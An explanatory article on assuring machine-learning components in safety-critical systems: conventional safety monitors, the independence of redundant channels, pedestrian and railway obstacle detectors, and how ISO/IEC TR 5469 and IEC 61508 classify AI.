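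Finally, the protection must be independent of the fault it protects against. Suppose the ordinary controller and the trip share a pressure sensor to save money, and the sensor sticks at 9 bar. The controller runs the pump harder to bring the pressure up to 10 bar, but the trip stays inactive because the reading is below its limit. The same fault has created the need for the trip and disabled it. Norwegian petroleum regulations require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers for this reason. Hauge and colleagues point out that using instruments and computers in more than one barrier makes the barriers dependent, because they tend to share design principles, surroundings and maintenance routines.

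### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a safe state when it detects a fault. For many machines, this state is "off". Railway signals near Gothenburg in Sweden were fail-safe. Two different programs controlled them, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but some of its systems can still be fail-safe, such as the one that controlled the wing slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. Two different programs on separate processors calculated how the slats and flaps should move, and the system disconnected if the results differed by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. The crew could then use backup procedures to continue the flight and land safely.

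The same design would not be enough for controls that the crew cannot do without, because comparing two channels can reveal that one is wrong but not which one. A system that has to keep working after a fault, called a fail-operational system, needs more channels. With three, a majority vote can exclude the faulty one. Comparing the remaining two can then detect another fault but not identify which channel has it. Another option is two pairs of channels. Each pair compares its own two results and switches itself off if they differ, leaving the other pair in control.

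Voting is also harder in continuous control than in a trip. The channels read their sensors at slightly different moments, so they calculate slightly different commands. If the permitted difference is too small, healthy channels will exclude each other, but if it is too large, a faulty channel can move the controls some way before the others exclude it. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the extra complexity can offset the gain from diversity. They see this as a problem mainly for continuous control, and much less for simple protection systems where any channel can act alone.

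Cars have both kinds of function. According to the National Academies, brakes have to stay operational, so manufacturers divide the hydraulics into two circuits, each typically serving one front wheel and the rear wheel on the opposite side. If one circuit leaks, the other still gives weaker but balanced braking. Switching off the engine after a fault in its electronics can strand the driver in a dangerous place, such as the fast lane of a motorway, so many cars have a "limp-home" mode with reduced power. The safest response depends on where the car is, which a simple fail-safe circuit does not detect.

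Fail-operational systems also often have the strictest targets. For aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic, the usual limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Two programs could meet this limit together if they failed independently, each about once in 30,000 hours. Testers could confirm each program's rate with roughly 90,000 hours of failure-free operation, but they would need about three billion hours to confirm that the two fail together only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. The certification of Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software did not rely on the diversity, which served only as an additional reason for confidence.

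## Conventional protection around a learned component

The pressure trip closes its valve at 12 bar whether a simple program or a neural network runs the pump. It depends only on the pressure, so engineers can assess it without knowing how the controller works. Designers can likewise add a safety monitor to a learned component that nobody can fully specify or test. A safety monitor is a separate component that checks another component's inputs, outputs or effects and can force a safe state. If engineers develop the monitor by conventional methods, the safety claim can rest mainly on it.

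### A transport vehicle that learns its routes

Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a driverless transport vehicle that works in a marked area without barriers to keep people out. Machine learning optimises its navigation, while protective sensors and a conventionally programmed speed adjustment prevent collisions. The collision protection has to meet much stricter requirements than on a vehicle that stays in its own lane, but engineers can assess it with proven methods. Mattiuzzo and colleagues therefore considered the vehicle compatible with the Machinery Directive, the European machine safety law in force in 2021.

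An example with invented figures shows how such protection could work. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and sensors on the wheels measure the speed *v*. The monitor calculates how much free space the vehicle needs to stop before it touches a person who is walking towards it:

$$d(v) = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_p\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

The first two terms are the distances the vehicle covers during the response time *t* and while braking at a rate *a*. The last term is how far the person walks in the meantime, at speed *v*ₚ. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 1 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the vehicle needs 4.5 metres at 1.5 m/s and 1.6 metres at 0.5 m/s. The protection then works in these steps:

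1. The network selects a route and requests a speed.
2. The monitor reads the scanner and the wheel sensors and calculates the highest speed at which the vehicle could still stop in time.
3. If the requested speed is higher, the monitor reduces it.
4. If the space is too short even for the lowest speed, or the scanner stops sending readings, the monitor cuts the power to the motor. Springs then apply the brakes and bring the vehicle to its safe state, a standstill.

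The scanner, the wheel sensors, the monitor's program and the brakes carry out the safety function, so together they must reach its SIL. The network needs no SIL if designers can show that it cannot interfere with the monitor's memory or timing, or keep the motor running after the monitor has cut the power.

The monitor stops the vehicle whether the obstacle is a person, a pallet or a cardboard box, so it does not have to recognise people. Stopping for all of them is usually acceptable in a factory.

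The network still affects the risk because it influences the number of demands on the monitor. Suppose the scanner fails to register one person in 100,000, perhaps because of very dark clothing. If the vehicle has to brake for ten people a day, the scanner misses someone about once in 27 years. If the network finds a shorter route past the canteen door and the vehicle has to brake for 100 people a day, the scanner misses someone about once in three years. Mattiuzzo and colleagues raise this issue for a robot that uses a learned strategy to load pallets, within size and weight limits enforced by the machine's design. Whoever assesses the risk has to assume a maximum rate of demands on the safety functions, and the learned strategy must not exceed it.

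### When the learned part sets the speed

In a variant of the transport vehicle, machine learning also optimises the speed adjustment. People cannot interpret the model, and it continues to learn in service. Mattiuzzo and colleagues judged this variant incompatible with the directive. The variant does not necessarily create new hazards, but no proven method could show that the risk was acceptably low.

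With the invented figures, the vehicle cannot stop in time if the network sets a speed of 1.5 m/s with only three metres free. No other part corrects the speed, so the network has become part of the safety function.

For this vehicle to comply, Mattiuzzo and colleagues would require recognised methods for developing such software and for checking that the safety function still reaches its SIL or performance level. They would also require a check after each learning step that the vehicle still stays within the limits in the risk assessment.

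Designers could avoid most of this by letting the network request any speed and having a conventional program enforce the maximum, as in the steps above. But the vehicle could then never drive faster than the formula allows, even in a corner where the network has learned that nobody walks. If the network was trained so that the vehicle could drive faster in such places, the program removes that benefit.

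### What makes a monitor feasible

This trade-off is central to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator. The report describes a safe region, in which the system causes no harm, and an effective region, in which tests have shown that the AI works well. The system has to stay inside both during normal operation, and the monitor has to act before the system leaves them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, add that engineers must be able to describe the permitted region in terms that are easier to assure than the AI.

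The monitor therefore has to be simpler than the component and check something easier than whether the output is right. As Adelard points out, if conventional software could work out the right output for every input, engineers would use it instead of the AI. For the transport vehicle, checking that the next 4.5 metres are free is much easier than finding a good route. AI-generated designs can also be easier to check than to produce. If a conventional simulation can reliably reject the bad ones, the AI can be allowed to produce many of them for each good one.

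Some checks become simple only after engineers change the system's surroundings. A network trained on well-lit images needs enough light, but "enough" is hard to define for an image. Adelard suggests installing extra lamps and monitoring the light level. A geofence uses satellite positioning to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area, which similarly replaces a judgement about the scene with a check on a few numbers.

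The monitor also has to detect the danger in time. It can check the component's output before the equipment acts on it, or wait for the effect on the equipment. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) favors waiting where possible, because intervening only at the last moment gives the component the most freedom. This works if the equipment changes slowly enough. The pressure vessel leaves four seconds between the limit and the burst, but a robot arm next to a worker may leave a few hundredths of a second.

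A monitor that stops a system too often makes the system useless. If a monitor checks ten images per second and raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000, it will stop the system an average of 3.6 times an hour. On a motorway, each unnecessary stop is also dangerous.

Finally, the monitor needs something safe to switch to. Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional backup could match the AI's abilities, since engineers chose AI for a task that conventional systems could not do. Control will usually have to pass to a person, who needs time to understand the situation. For a vehicle that has lost all its sensors, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an "eyes closed" strategy, such as slowing to a stop while avoiding anywhere other vehicles could reach.

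### Why perception is the hard case

The transport vehicle can stop for every object because it is slow. A car at 50 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. If it braked for every object within that distance that could move into its path, it would hardly get down a street with parked cars and people on the pavement. So it has to distinguish a child at the kerb from a litter bin, which is the task developers gave the neural network.

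A monitor for the pedestrian detector therefore has a problem that the trip does not, because "no pedestrian" is a normal output that passes a range check. Without another source of information, the monitor cannot distinguish an empty road from a missed person.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tried to find such errors from the way the detector's output changes over time. In their framework, called FAME, engineers write each safety rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured values change. An example rule is

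$$G\big((\text{distance} < 30 \,\land\, \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{confidence} > 0.8)\big)$$

where *G* means "always" and *F* means "at some point within the stated interval". In words, whenever there is a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A tool translates the rule into a small C++ program that reads the detector's outputs as they arrive. If they break the rule, the program raises a signal that can trigger an emergency stop, a switch to a backup controller or slower driving.

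Yang and Wang tested a related rule in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a widely used detector. For any object the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, its confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor that checked this rule used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed to meet the safety requirement in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures.

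In one of these runs, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised the alarm because a person it was tracking had vanished without leaving the area. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the alarm has to come early in the gap to be useful. The experiment counted the failures the monitor detected and did not measure how many collisions it would have prevented.

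In both runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, which the monitor's rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must not be classified as a statue. Testers can use this rule in the simulator because its data show which objects are real pedestrians. A car on the road lacks this information, so its monitor cannot use the rule.

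The same weakness affects anyone the detector never finds, because the tested rule applies only to objects the detector has already classified as pedestrians. If a person steps out from behind a van and the detector misses them, the rule has nothing to check. The results are therefore good evidence only that a simple monitor can catch failures where the detector has already found someone but then loses them or has low confidence in the detection. Because the test included only 31 failures, the share the monitor catches in scenes like these could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

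Yang and Wang also argue that developers could use such a monitor to split a requirement at ASIL D, the highest level in ISO 26262, between the complex detector and a simpler part. ISO 26262 allows such a split only between sufficiently independent parts, and a monitor that gets all its information about people from the detector is hard to call independent of it.

### Detecting unfamiliar and difficult images

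Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to look for images unlike those the detector was trained on. Many methods compare an image, or the activity it causes inside the network, with the training data and raise an alarm if the difference is too large.

Other methods produce a confidence value. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one in which the network learns to output a confidence *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, the algorithm scores the mixture

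$$cP + (1-c)\,T$$

where *T* is the correct answer. By lowering *c* on a hard example, the network moves the mixture towards the correct answer and reduces its error, but the algorithm adds a penalty for low confidence. The network therefore learns to output a low *c* mainly where it would otherwise be wrong. A different method changes the most important parts of the input slightly and counts how often the answer stays the same. But a network can give the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar image, so a stable answer may still be wrong.

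Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. The training data determine which inputs such a monitor treats as familiar, so it shares many of the learned detector's problems. Adelard also warns that a confidence value is not a probability and should not be used in a reliability calculation.

Measurements support this caution. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors for YOLOv8, a newer detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs with 10,777 people. Each monitor accepts or rejects whole images. The researchers set its threshold so that it would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They then counted the share of people that the detector found in the accepted images:

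| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| KNN, which measures the distance to similar training images | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ViM, which looks for unusual patterns of activity | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| KGFP, trained to predict missed people | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

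On everyday photographs, the standard methods for recognizing unfamiliar inputs hardly helped to identify images in which the detector had missed someone. Given one such image and one in which the detector had found everyone, they rated the first as riskier in only 52% to 54% of cases, when guessing would get 50%. This is probably because the detector often misses people who are small or half hidden in ordinary scenes, which can be difficult for it without being unfamiliar.

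The paper's own monitor, KGFP, was trained on about 58,000 images labelled by whether the detector had found every person. It converts the detector's internal activity and the output of DINO, a general-purpose image network, into two lists of 64 numbers each, and treats a large angle between the lists as a warning. On everyday photographs, the monitor removed more than half of the misses from the accepted images.

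The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the photographs that KGFP accepted, and 28.6% of those in bad weather. On unfamiliar images, which included cartoons and tattoos as well as bad weather, it missed about two thirds of the people. The paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this. The bad-weather figures are the most relevant to cars, which will rarely encounter cartoons on the road, and the improvement in bad weather was small.

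KGFP is also a trained network, so its developers would face the same questions about specification and testing as the detector's developers. It uses the same camera image as the detector, so dirt on the lens affects both. It needs a second large network to run alongside the first, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the resulting delay for later work. Such a monitor can reduce the number of people who go undetected, but it cannot carry a SIL as the transport vehicle's scanner can.

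### Second sensors, diverse networks and dependence

A second sensor gives the monitor information that does not come from the camera. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, works in the dark and detects objects without being trained to recognise their shapes. One of the simplest checks in Adelard's 2021 report for ONR compares a distance measured by lidar with the distance calculated from a pair of cameras. A second network with a different structure and different training data is cheaper, since it can use the existing camera.

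How much protection a conventional check adds to a learned detector depends on whether the two miss the same people. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the check misses one in 100. Out of 100,000 people, the detector misses 100. If their failures are independent, the check also misses 1% of those 100, so only one person in 100,000 is missed by both.

But, as with independently written programs, the cases that defeat one channel tend to be hard for the other too, such as people who are far away, badly lit or half hidden. If the check misses 30 of the detector's 100, the pair misses 30 people in 100,000, or 3 in 10,000. That is 30 times as many as under independence, although neither device has become any worse on its own. In general,

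$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{detector misses})$$

The last factor is the one that matters, and a check's overall error rate is a poor measure of it because most people in a typical test are easy to detect. Testers can measure it by running the check on people the detector has missed. To show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 1% of them, testers need about 300 such cases, and the check must catch every one. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, finding 300 cases takes a representative sample of about 300,000 pedestrians.

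Adding more sensors raises the same problem. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if one object in 20 is hidden from all five, the vote can detect at most 95%.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain that some shared causes are easier to handle than others. Rain degrades several sensors at once, but their errors will probably differ, so comparing their outputs can reveal a problem. If none of the training sets included a certain kind of object, all the sensors may miss it, and the comparison would then reveal nothing. Using a different type of sensor is therefore probably a better defence than training a second network on similar images, though it does not protect against causes such as a parked van blocking every sensor's view.

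They also propose that the system use a model of its surroundings to predict each sensor's next reading, then compare the prediction with the actual reading. If only the front cameras' readings differ from the predictions, sun glare may be the cause. If most sensors' readings differ, something in the surroundings has probably changed. When the sensor data does not show whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, the system retains both possibilities and selects an action that is safe for either.

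### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for freight trains with no staff on board as a thought experiment about certification. The design illustrates how much a calculation can establish if it assumes independence. The signalling system already keeps other trains away, so the obstacle detector only has to find unexpected objects, such as people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing.

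AI is used for only one safety-critical task, perception. A conventional control program, developed to SIL 4, decides what to do when the detector reports an obstacle. If the obstacle is far away, the program slows the train with the normal brakes in case the track clears, and stops it if the obstacle remains. If the obstacle is too close for the normal brakes, the program applies the emergency brakes. If the detector reports that it has failed, the train stops, and a person has to control it remotely or come aboard.

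Each detection module has two channels, each with its own camera and processor. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network, although both could use neural networks if they are trained differently. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and reports a failure if the channels disagree for too long. The complete detector has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear. Unless a voter or other hardware is faulty, an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

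Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate the result. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. If all the misses are independent, the rate of unnoticed obstacles per hour is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times \left(0.04 \times 0.04\right)^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

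The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, so the design's rate appears to be almost 300 times lower than it needs to be. A single module would not meet this limit. The paper gives its rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the same formula yields about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The 4% miss rate is an assumption based on reports that neither kind of image processing currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles. The assumption that the channels fail independently matters far more. To stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the six channels together may miss at most one obstacle in about 830,000, while each channel misses one in 25. If just one in 33,000 of a channel's misses had a cause that also defeated the other five, those misses alone would bring the train to its limit. The study of oil and gas installations suggested that common cause failures make up 11% to 20% of failures in ordinary devices.

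Peleska and colleagues propose a way to test whether the two channels are independent. An existing algorithm first finds the pixels that led each channel to its answer. One channel might recognise a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. A chi-squared test, a standard statistical test for a link between two variables, is then used to check whether the two sets of pixels are related over a large set of images. If they are, developers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Peleska and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

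That conclusion does not follow, because two channels can recognise a car by different features and still both miss it at dusk, when neither the wheels nor the grille is visible. Many of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs were unrelated too, yet the programs failed on the same difficult inputs. A test that finds no link may also be too weak to detect a small one, and here a link of one in 33,000 is enough.

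A direct test would be more convincing. Testers could run all six channels on recorded obstacles and count how many all six miss. To support the limit with 95% confidence, they would need about 2.5 million independent, representative obstacles with no joint misses, which is a lot for events that happen only occasionally on railways.

The design deals better with causes that the channels can detect. In thick fog, successive images look alike and show no clear shapes, and in a sandstorm they look like random noise. At least one channel should detect such a condition, and the train then stops. The researchers limit their claim to trains travelling at no more than 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware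 faults.

### Safe use of AI and its limits

Winther and Fredriksen, from the Norwegian Institute for Energy Technology, argue that conventional equipment can often take care of safety while AI improves performance, which is usually what people want from it. They call this "safe use of AI". They argue that much research is misdirected because it aims to make the AI itself safe, which restricts what the AI may do and is very hard to demonstrate.

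Winther and Fredriksen prefer an arrangement in which the equipment already has an independent safety function, like the trip on the pressure vessel. The AI replaces the ordinary controller most of the time, and a monitor can return control to the ordinary controller. If the AI performs badly, the trip acts more often and production suffers, but they regard this as a problem of reliability rather than safety. Because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works, the AI may even continue to learn in service.

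Conventional protection reduces risk as intended only while the number of demands on it stays within what the risk assessment assumed. If a pressure trip fails on one demand in 500 and there is one demand every ten years, the vessel bursts once in 5,000 years on average. If a learned controller lets the pressure rise too far once a year, the vessel bursts once in 500 years on average, even though the trip has not changed. A monitor used to limit these demands therefore has a safety role too, and engineers have to develop it accordingly.

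In their other arrangement, there is no separate safety function. The old controller used to keep the equipment safe by itself and now serves as a backup for the AI. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that designers must support:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its permitted bounds and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
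- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The second claim needs new evidence even if the old controller has worked well for years, because during that time it avoided difficult situations. As a backup, it takes over only after the AI has brought the system close to danger. Whether it can still recover depends on how fast the equipment changes.

The argument for safe use is convincing for factories, process plants and other places where a few measurements can detect the danger and the equipment can stop. It also applies to learned components that only add to protection that is already adequate. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a large machine tool with conventional guards and sensors, to which the manufacturer adds a learned system that sounds a warning when someone enters the danger zone. If the warning fails, the guards and sensors still work, though operators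 might have come to rely on the sound.

This approach is less convincing for cars. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable in the road and avoid collisions by using lidar or radar with simple rules. The cable would have to be laid in every road the car uses. Simple rules can stop a car for a solid object directly ahead, which is useful whatever else the car contains, but they would not slow the car for a child who is still on the pavement.

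Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option in some cases, such as autonomous driving. Designers can still rely less on the learned detector by limiting the car's speed or keeping it on roads without pedestrians. If the car has to drive at normal speed where children play, no conventional monitor can recognise them in the detector's place, so the designers have to justify the detector's own reliability.

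## How standards classify and restrict AI technology

If no conventional monitor can do a pedestrian detector's job, the detector has to be part of the safety function. Whether the standards allow this depends on the edition of the standard, the type of AI and how the AI is used.

### What the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 restricts

Many engineers believe that IEC 61508 rules out AI above SIL 1. The Analog Devices blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by a safety engineer, says that the software part of the standard lists AI as not recommended at SIL 2 or higher and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) gives the same reading and adds that IEC 60880, for nuclear power plants, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, ban AI at high integrity levels.

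The entry behind this belief is much narrower. It is the fifth row in a table of software architecture techniques, and its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it concerns AI that reacts to a fault in the control system. The neighbouring rows support this reading, because those before it list other ways of handling faults, such as error-detecting codes, and the next one covers software that reorganises itself after a fault.

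If the sensor in the pressure trip failed, an ordinary trip would close the valve. An AI program could instead correct the fault by estimating the pressure from the pump speed, so that the plant can keep running. The table grades AI fault correction NR, or positively not recommended, from SIL 2 to SIL 4. This row does not apply to a pedestrian detector, because its normal function is to find pedestrians, not to correct faults in the control system.

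Developers can still use a technique graded NR, but they should explain their reasons in detail during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The explanation has to address the properties that the technique makes harder to achieve. For AI fault correction, these include freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. The row for AI fault correction creates no such duty at SIL 1.

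Another part of the standard describes AI quite favourably, as an efficient way to support fault forecasting, maintenance and supervision, because people can derive its rules from the specification and check them against it. This description fits the rule-based programs of the 1980s, not networks trained on data. Ladkin considers the older programs mostly suitable for the usual verification methods. The 2010 edition therefore discourages one use of an AI technology that engineers can largely check, but has no specific rule for trained networks, which they cannot.

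The narrow reading is correct, but it helps the developers of a pedestrian detector very little. Their main obstacle is the other software requirements they still have to meet, including a full specification and a design that reviewers can understand.

Braband, of the railway company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose treating a learned component's errors statistically, by giving the component part of the function's allowance for random dangerous failures. For example, a SIL 2 function in continuous use must have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the hardware takes up 4 × 10⁻⁷, the learned component may have at most 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one failure in 190 years.

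To apply this, Braband and Schäbe would require either that the component classifies all its training data correctly or that developers can calculate its error probability accurately. The first is not enough, since a network can memorise its training images and still fail on new ones. The second again raises the difficulties of testing for very low failure rates.

### Technology classes and usage levels

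In January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It classifies AI in safety-related systems on two scales, one for the technology and one for its use.

To find the technology class, engineers first list the properties the component needs for its task, such as predictable behaviour. They then ask whether known methods can provide these properties:

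- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the missing properties.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a suitable set of additional methods.

The class depends on the algorithm, the task and current knowledge. A neural network that estimates a battery's charge might be in class II, while a similar one that interprets street scenes is in class III. The second could move to class II if researchers found better methods. Classification is easiest where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, because engineers can then check the model against that relationship.

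The usage level depends on what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that makes a car brake for pedestrians |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network that tells technicians a valve may be sticking |
| B1 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the pressure trip |
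| B2 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool that writes code for a pressure display |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one | A program on a separate computer that forecasts energy costs |

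The scheme bases its recommendation on both scales. For class I, developers can follow existing standards at every usage level. For class II at levels A to C, they must also meet a set of additional requirements specific to the use. For class III at these levels, no suitable set of requirements is known, so the scheme offers no way to justify the component. At level D, engineers can use any class, provided that conventional measures keep the component separate. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) adds that level D also allows models that continue to learn in service.

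To work out the additional requirements for class II, developers divide the component's creation and use into three stages, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists as data acquisition, knowledge induction and output generation. For each stage, developers choose the properties that matter, find methods that achieve them and set acceptance criteria. For a pedestrian detector, these criteria might include a minimum number of wheelchair users photographed at night for the first stage, a maximum miss rate on separate test images for the second, and a maximum time to process an image for the third.

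The scheme is an example for guidance, not a set of rules. The technical report covers only AI used in protective functions or in their development. It contains no methods for using AI to make equipment inherently safe or to inform users about remaining risks. Flehmig and colleagues describe it as an initial guide that leaves gaps.

### Three components and a doubtful case

The small, fixed decision tree in the die-casting plant is in class I because engineers can read all its rules. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, of the train manufacturer Alstom, similarly regard models that people can interpret directly as the only safe source of trustworthy explanations at present. Methods that explain a complex model afterwards only approximate its reasoning.

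The tree's usage level is less obvious, but A1 is the more careful choice. The tree looks for faults, and the technical report gives diagnosis as an example of level A2, but that level is for AI that cannot decide automatically, and this tree can stop the plant. The result is the same at either level because existing standards are enough for class I.

A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is clearly at level A1, but its class is debatable. Newer guidance such as ISO/PAS 8800 provides additional methods for data and testing, which is a reason to choose class II. But class II requires methods that provide the properties the task needs, and no one has shown that these methods can make a detector reach the low failure rates that the higher SILs require. Class III seems right for a detector that has to reach those rates alone. Class II is defensible if other protection provides most of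 the risk reduction and the detector's own target is modest enough to test. If the detector only sounds an extra warning and the existing protection is sufficient without it, it belongs at level C.

If programmers use a large language model to write code for the pressure trip, the usage level is B1, because the model is used only during development and the finished trip closes the valve automatically. The model is probably in class III, so the scheme, taken literally, provides no way to justify using it.

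That result is too strict if engineers check everything the language model produces as they would a colleague's work. If they use the code without checking it, the model counts as a code generator, and the evidence that IEC 61508 requires for one would be hard to provide. Checking is also weaker if the same model writes both the program and its tests, because a misunderstanding of the requirement could affect both.

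Levels C and D can be difficult to tell apart, even with a detailed design. Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space on board, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, forecasts how the gas will spread, and shows operators the uncertainty of each forecast. A separate conventional system stops the fuel transfer when the gas reaches the lowest concentration at which it can burn.

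Level C fits the design better than level D, which Flehmig and colleagues assign to the forecasts because the shutdown works without the forecasts. The technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the number of demands on a safety system. The forecasts are meant to reduce those demands by letting operators act early and avoid the shutdown. If a forecast is wrongly reassuring, operators may wait and the shutdown will have to act more often. The shutdown's risk calculation should therefore not assume that the forecasts are always right.

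### Ladkin's objection to the split between model and algorithm

The technical report divides an AI component into a model, which contains the learned information, and an algorithm, which uses that information to produce answers. In the pedestrian detector, the weights would be the model and the inference code would be the algorithm. On this view, the algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often use IEC 61508 to show that it is correct.

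Ladkin argues that the division does not fit adaptive flight control, one of the first safety-critical uses of neural networks. In 1989, a DC-10 lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew had to steer with engine thrust alone. NASA later flew a similar aircraft, an MD-11, in which a neural network converted the pilots' normal control inputs into thrust commands. Engineers trained the network in advance, and it continued to adapt during flight. In the early 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter whose adaptive system was meant to let the pilot fly normally after some control surfaces failed.

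An adaptive controller works in a loop:

1. Sensors measure the aircraft and its surroundings.
2. A model combines the readings into a description of the current situation.
3. The adaptive controller, which contains the neural network, uses this description to calculate commands.
4. The commands change the aircraft's movement, and the sensors measure the result.

In Ladkin's comparison, the part called the model only describes the current situation. The controller takes the place of the algorithm, but it contains the learned network and determines how the aircraft moves, so a wrong command could cause a crash. Treating the controller as a library is therefore misleading, and the methods in IEC 61508 could not plausibly assure it.

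Supporters of the technical report could instead treat the network's weights as the model and the code that applies them as the algorithm. This division works reasonably well for a network with fixed weights. The report mentions prediction only as an example, so Ladkin's further point that a controller produces commands whereas an algorithm produces predictions is not decisive.

When a neural network adapts in flight, the aircraft also carries the program that changes the network's weights, so this program is part of the safety problem. Even if the program's code is correct, data from a faulty sensor could train the network to give dangerous commands.

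If Ladkin is right, showing that the algorithm complies with IEC 61508 provides little assurance for such a controller. Checks before the first flight are also insufficient, because the network can change afterwards. Any safety function that limits the danger has to sit between the controller and the parts that move the aircraft, where it could, for example, block commands that would overload the wings. Ladkin concludes that the technical report does not fill the gap in electrotechnical standards for adaptive controllers.

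The objection weakens the advice on developing the two parts more than it weakens the classification itself. An adaptive flight controller would be at level A1 and probably in class III, which is the right class because nobody knows how to assure such a controller.

Ladkin also criticises the report for leaving both "model" and "algorithm" undefined. The published version does define "AI model", as a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something, but its list of definitions does not include "algorithm". For components that answer questions, Ladkin suggests a more practical test, in which analysts identify the questions the component will receive from the rest of the system and determine whether it answers them accurately. An adaptive controller would have to be accurate for every input within its permitted range of operation.

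### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to the technology classes. The 2025 draft of Part 1, which BSI opened for public comment, applied the standard to class I software. It applied the standard to class II software only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification on AI and functional safety. It mentioned class III only in a note on hardware. Under that draft, the processor running a class III pedestrian detector could have a SIL, but the standard would not apply to the detector's software.

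By contrast, the scope in BSI's public version of the 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, lists classes I, II and III, but the sentence is incomplete and mentions no condition for class II or III. The drafts also place the definitions of the classes under different clause numbers. If Part 3 applied to class III, developers would have to meet software requirements that, by definition, are not enough for their technology.

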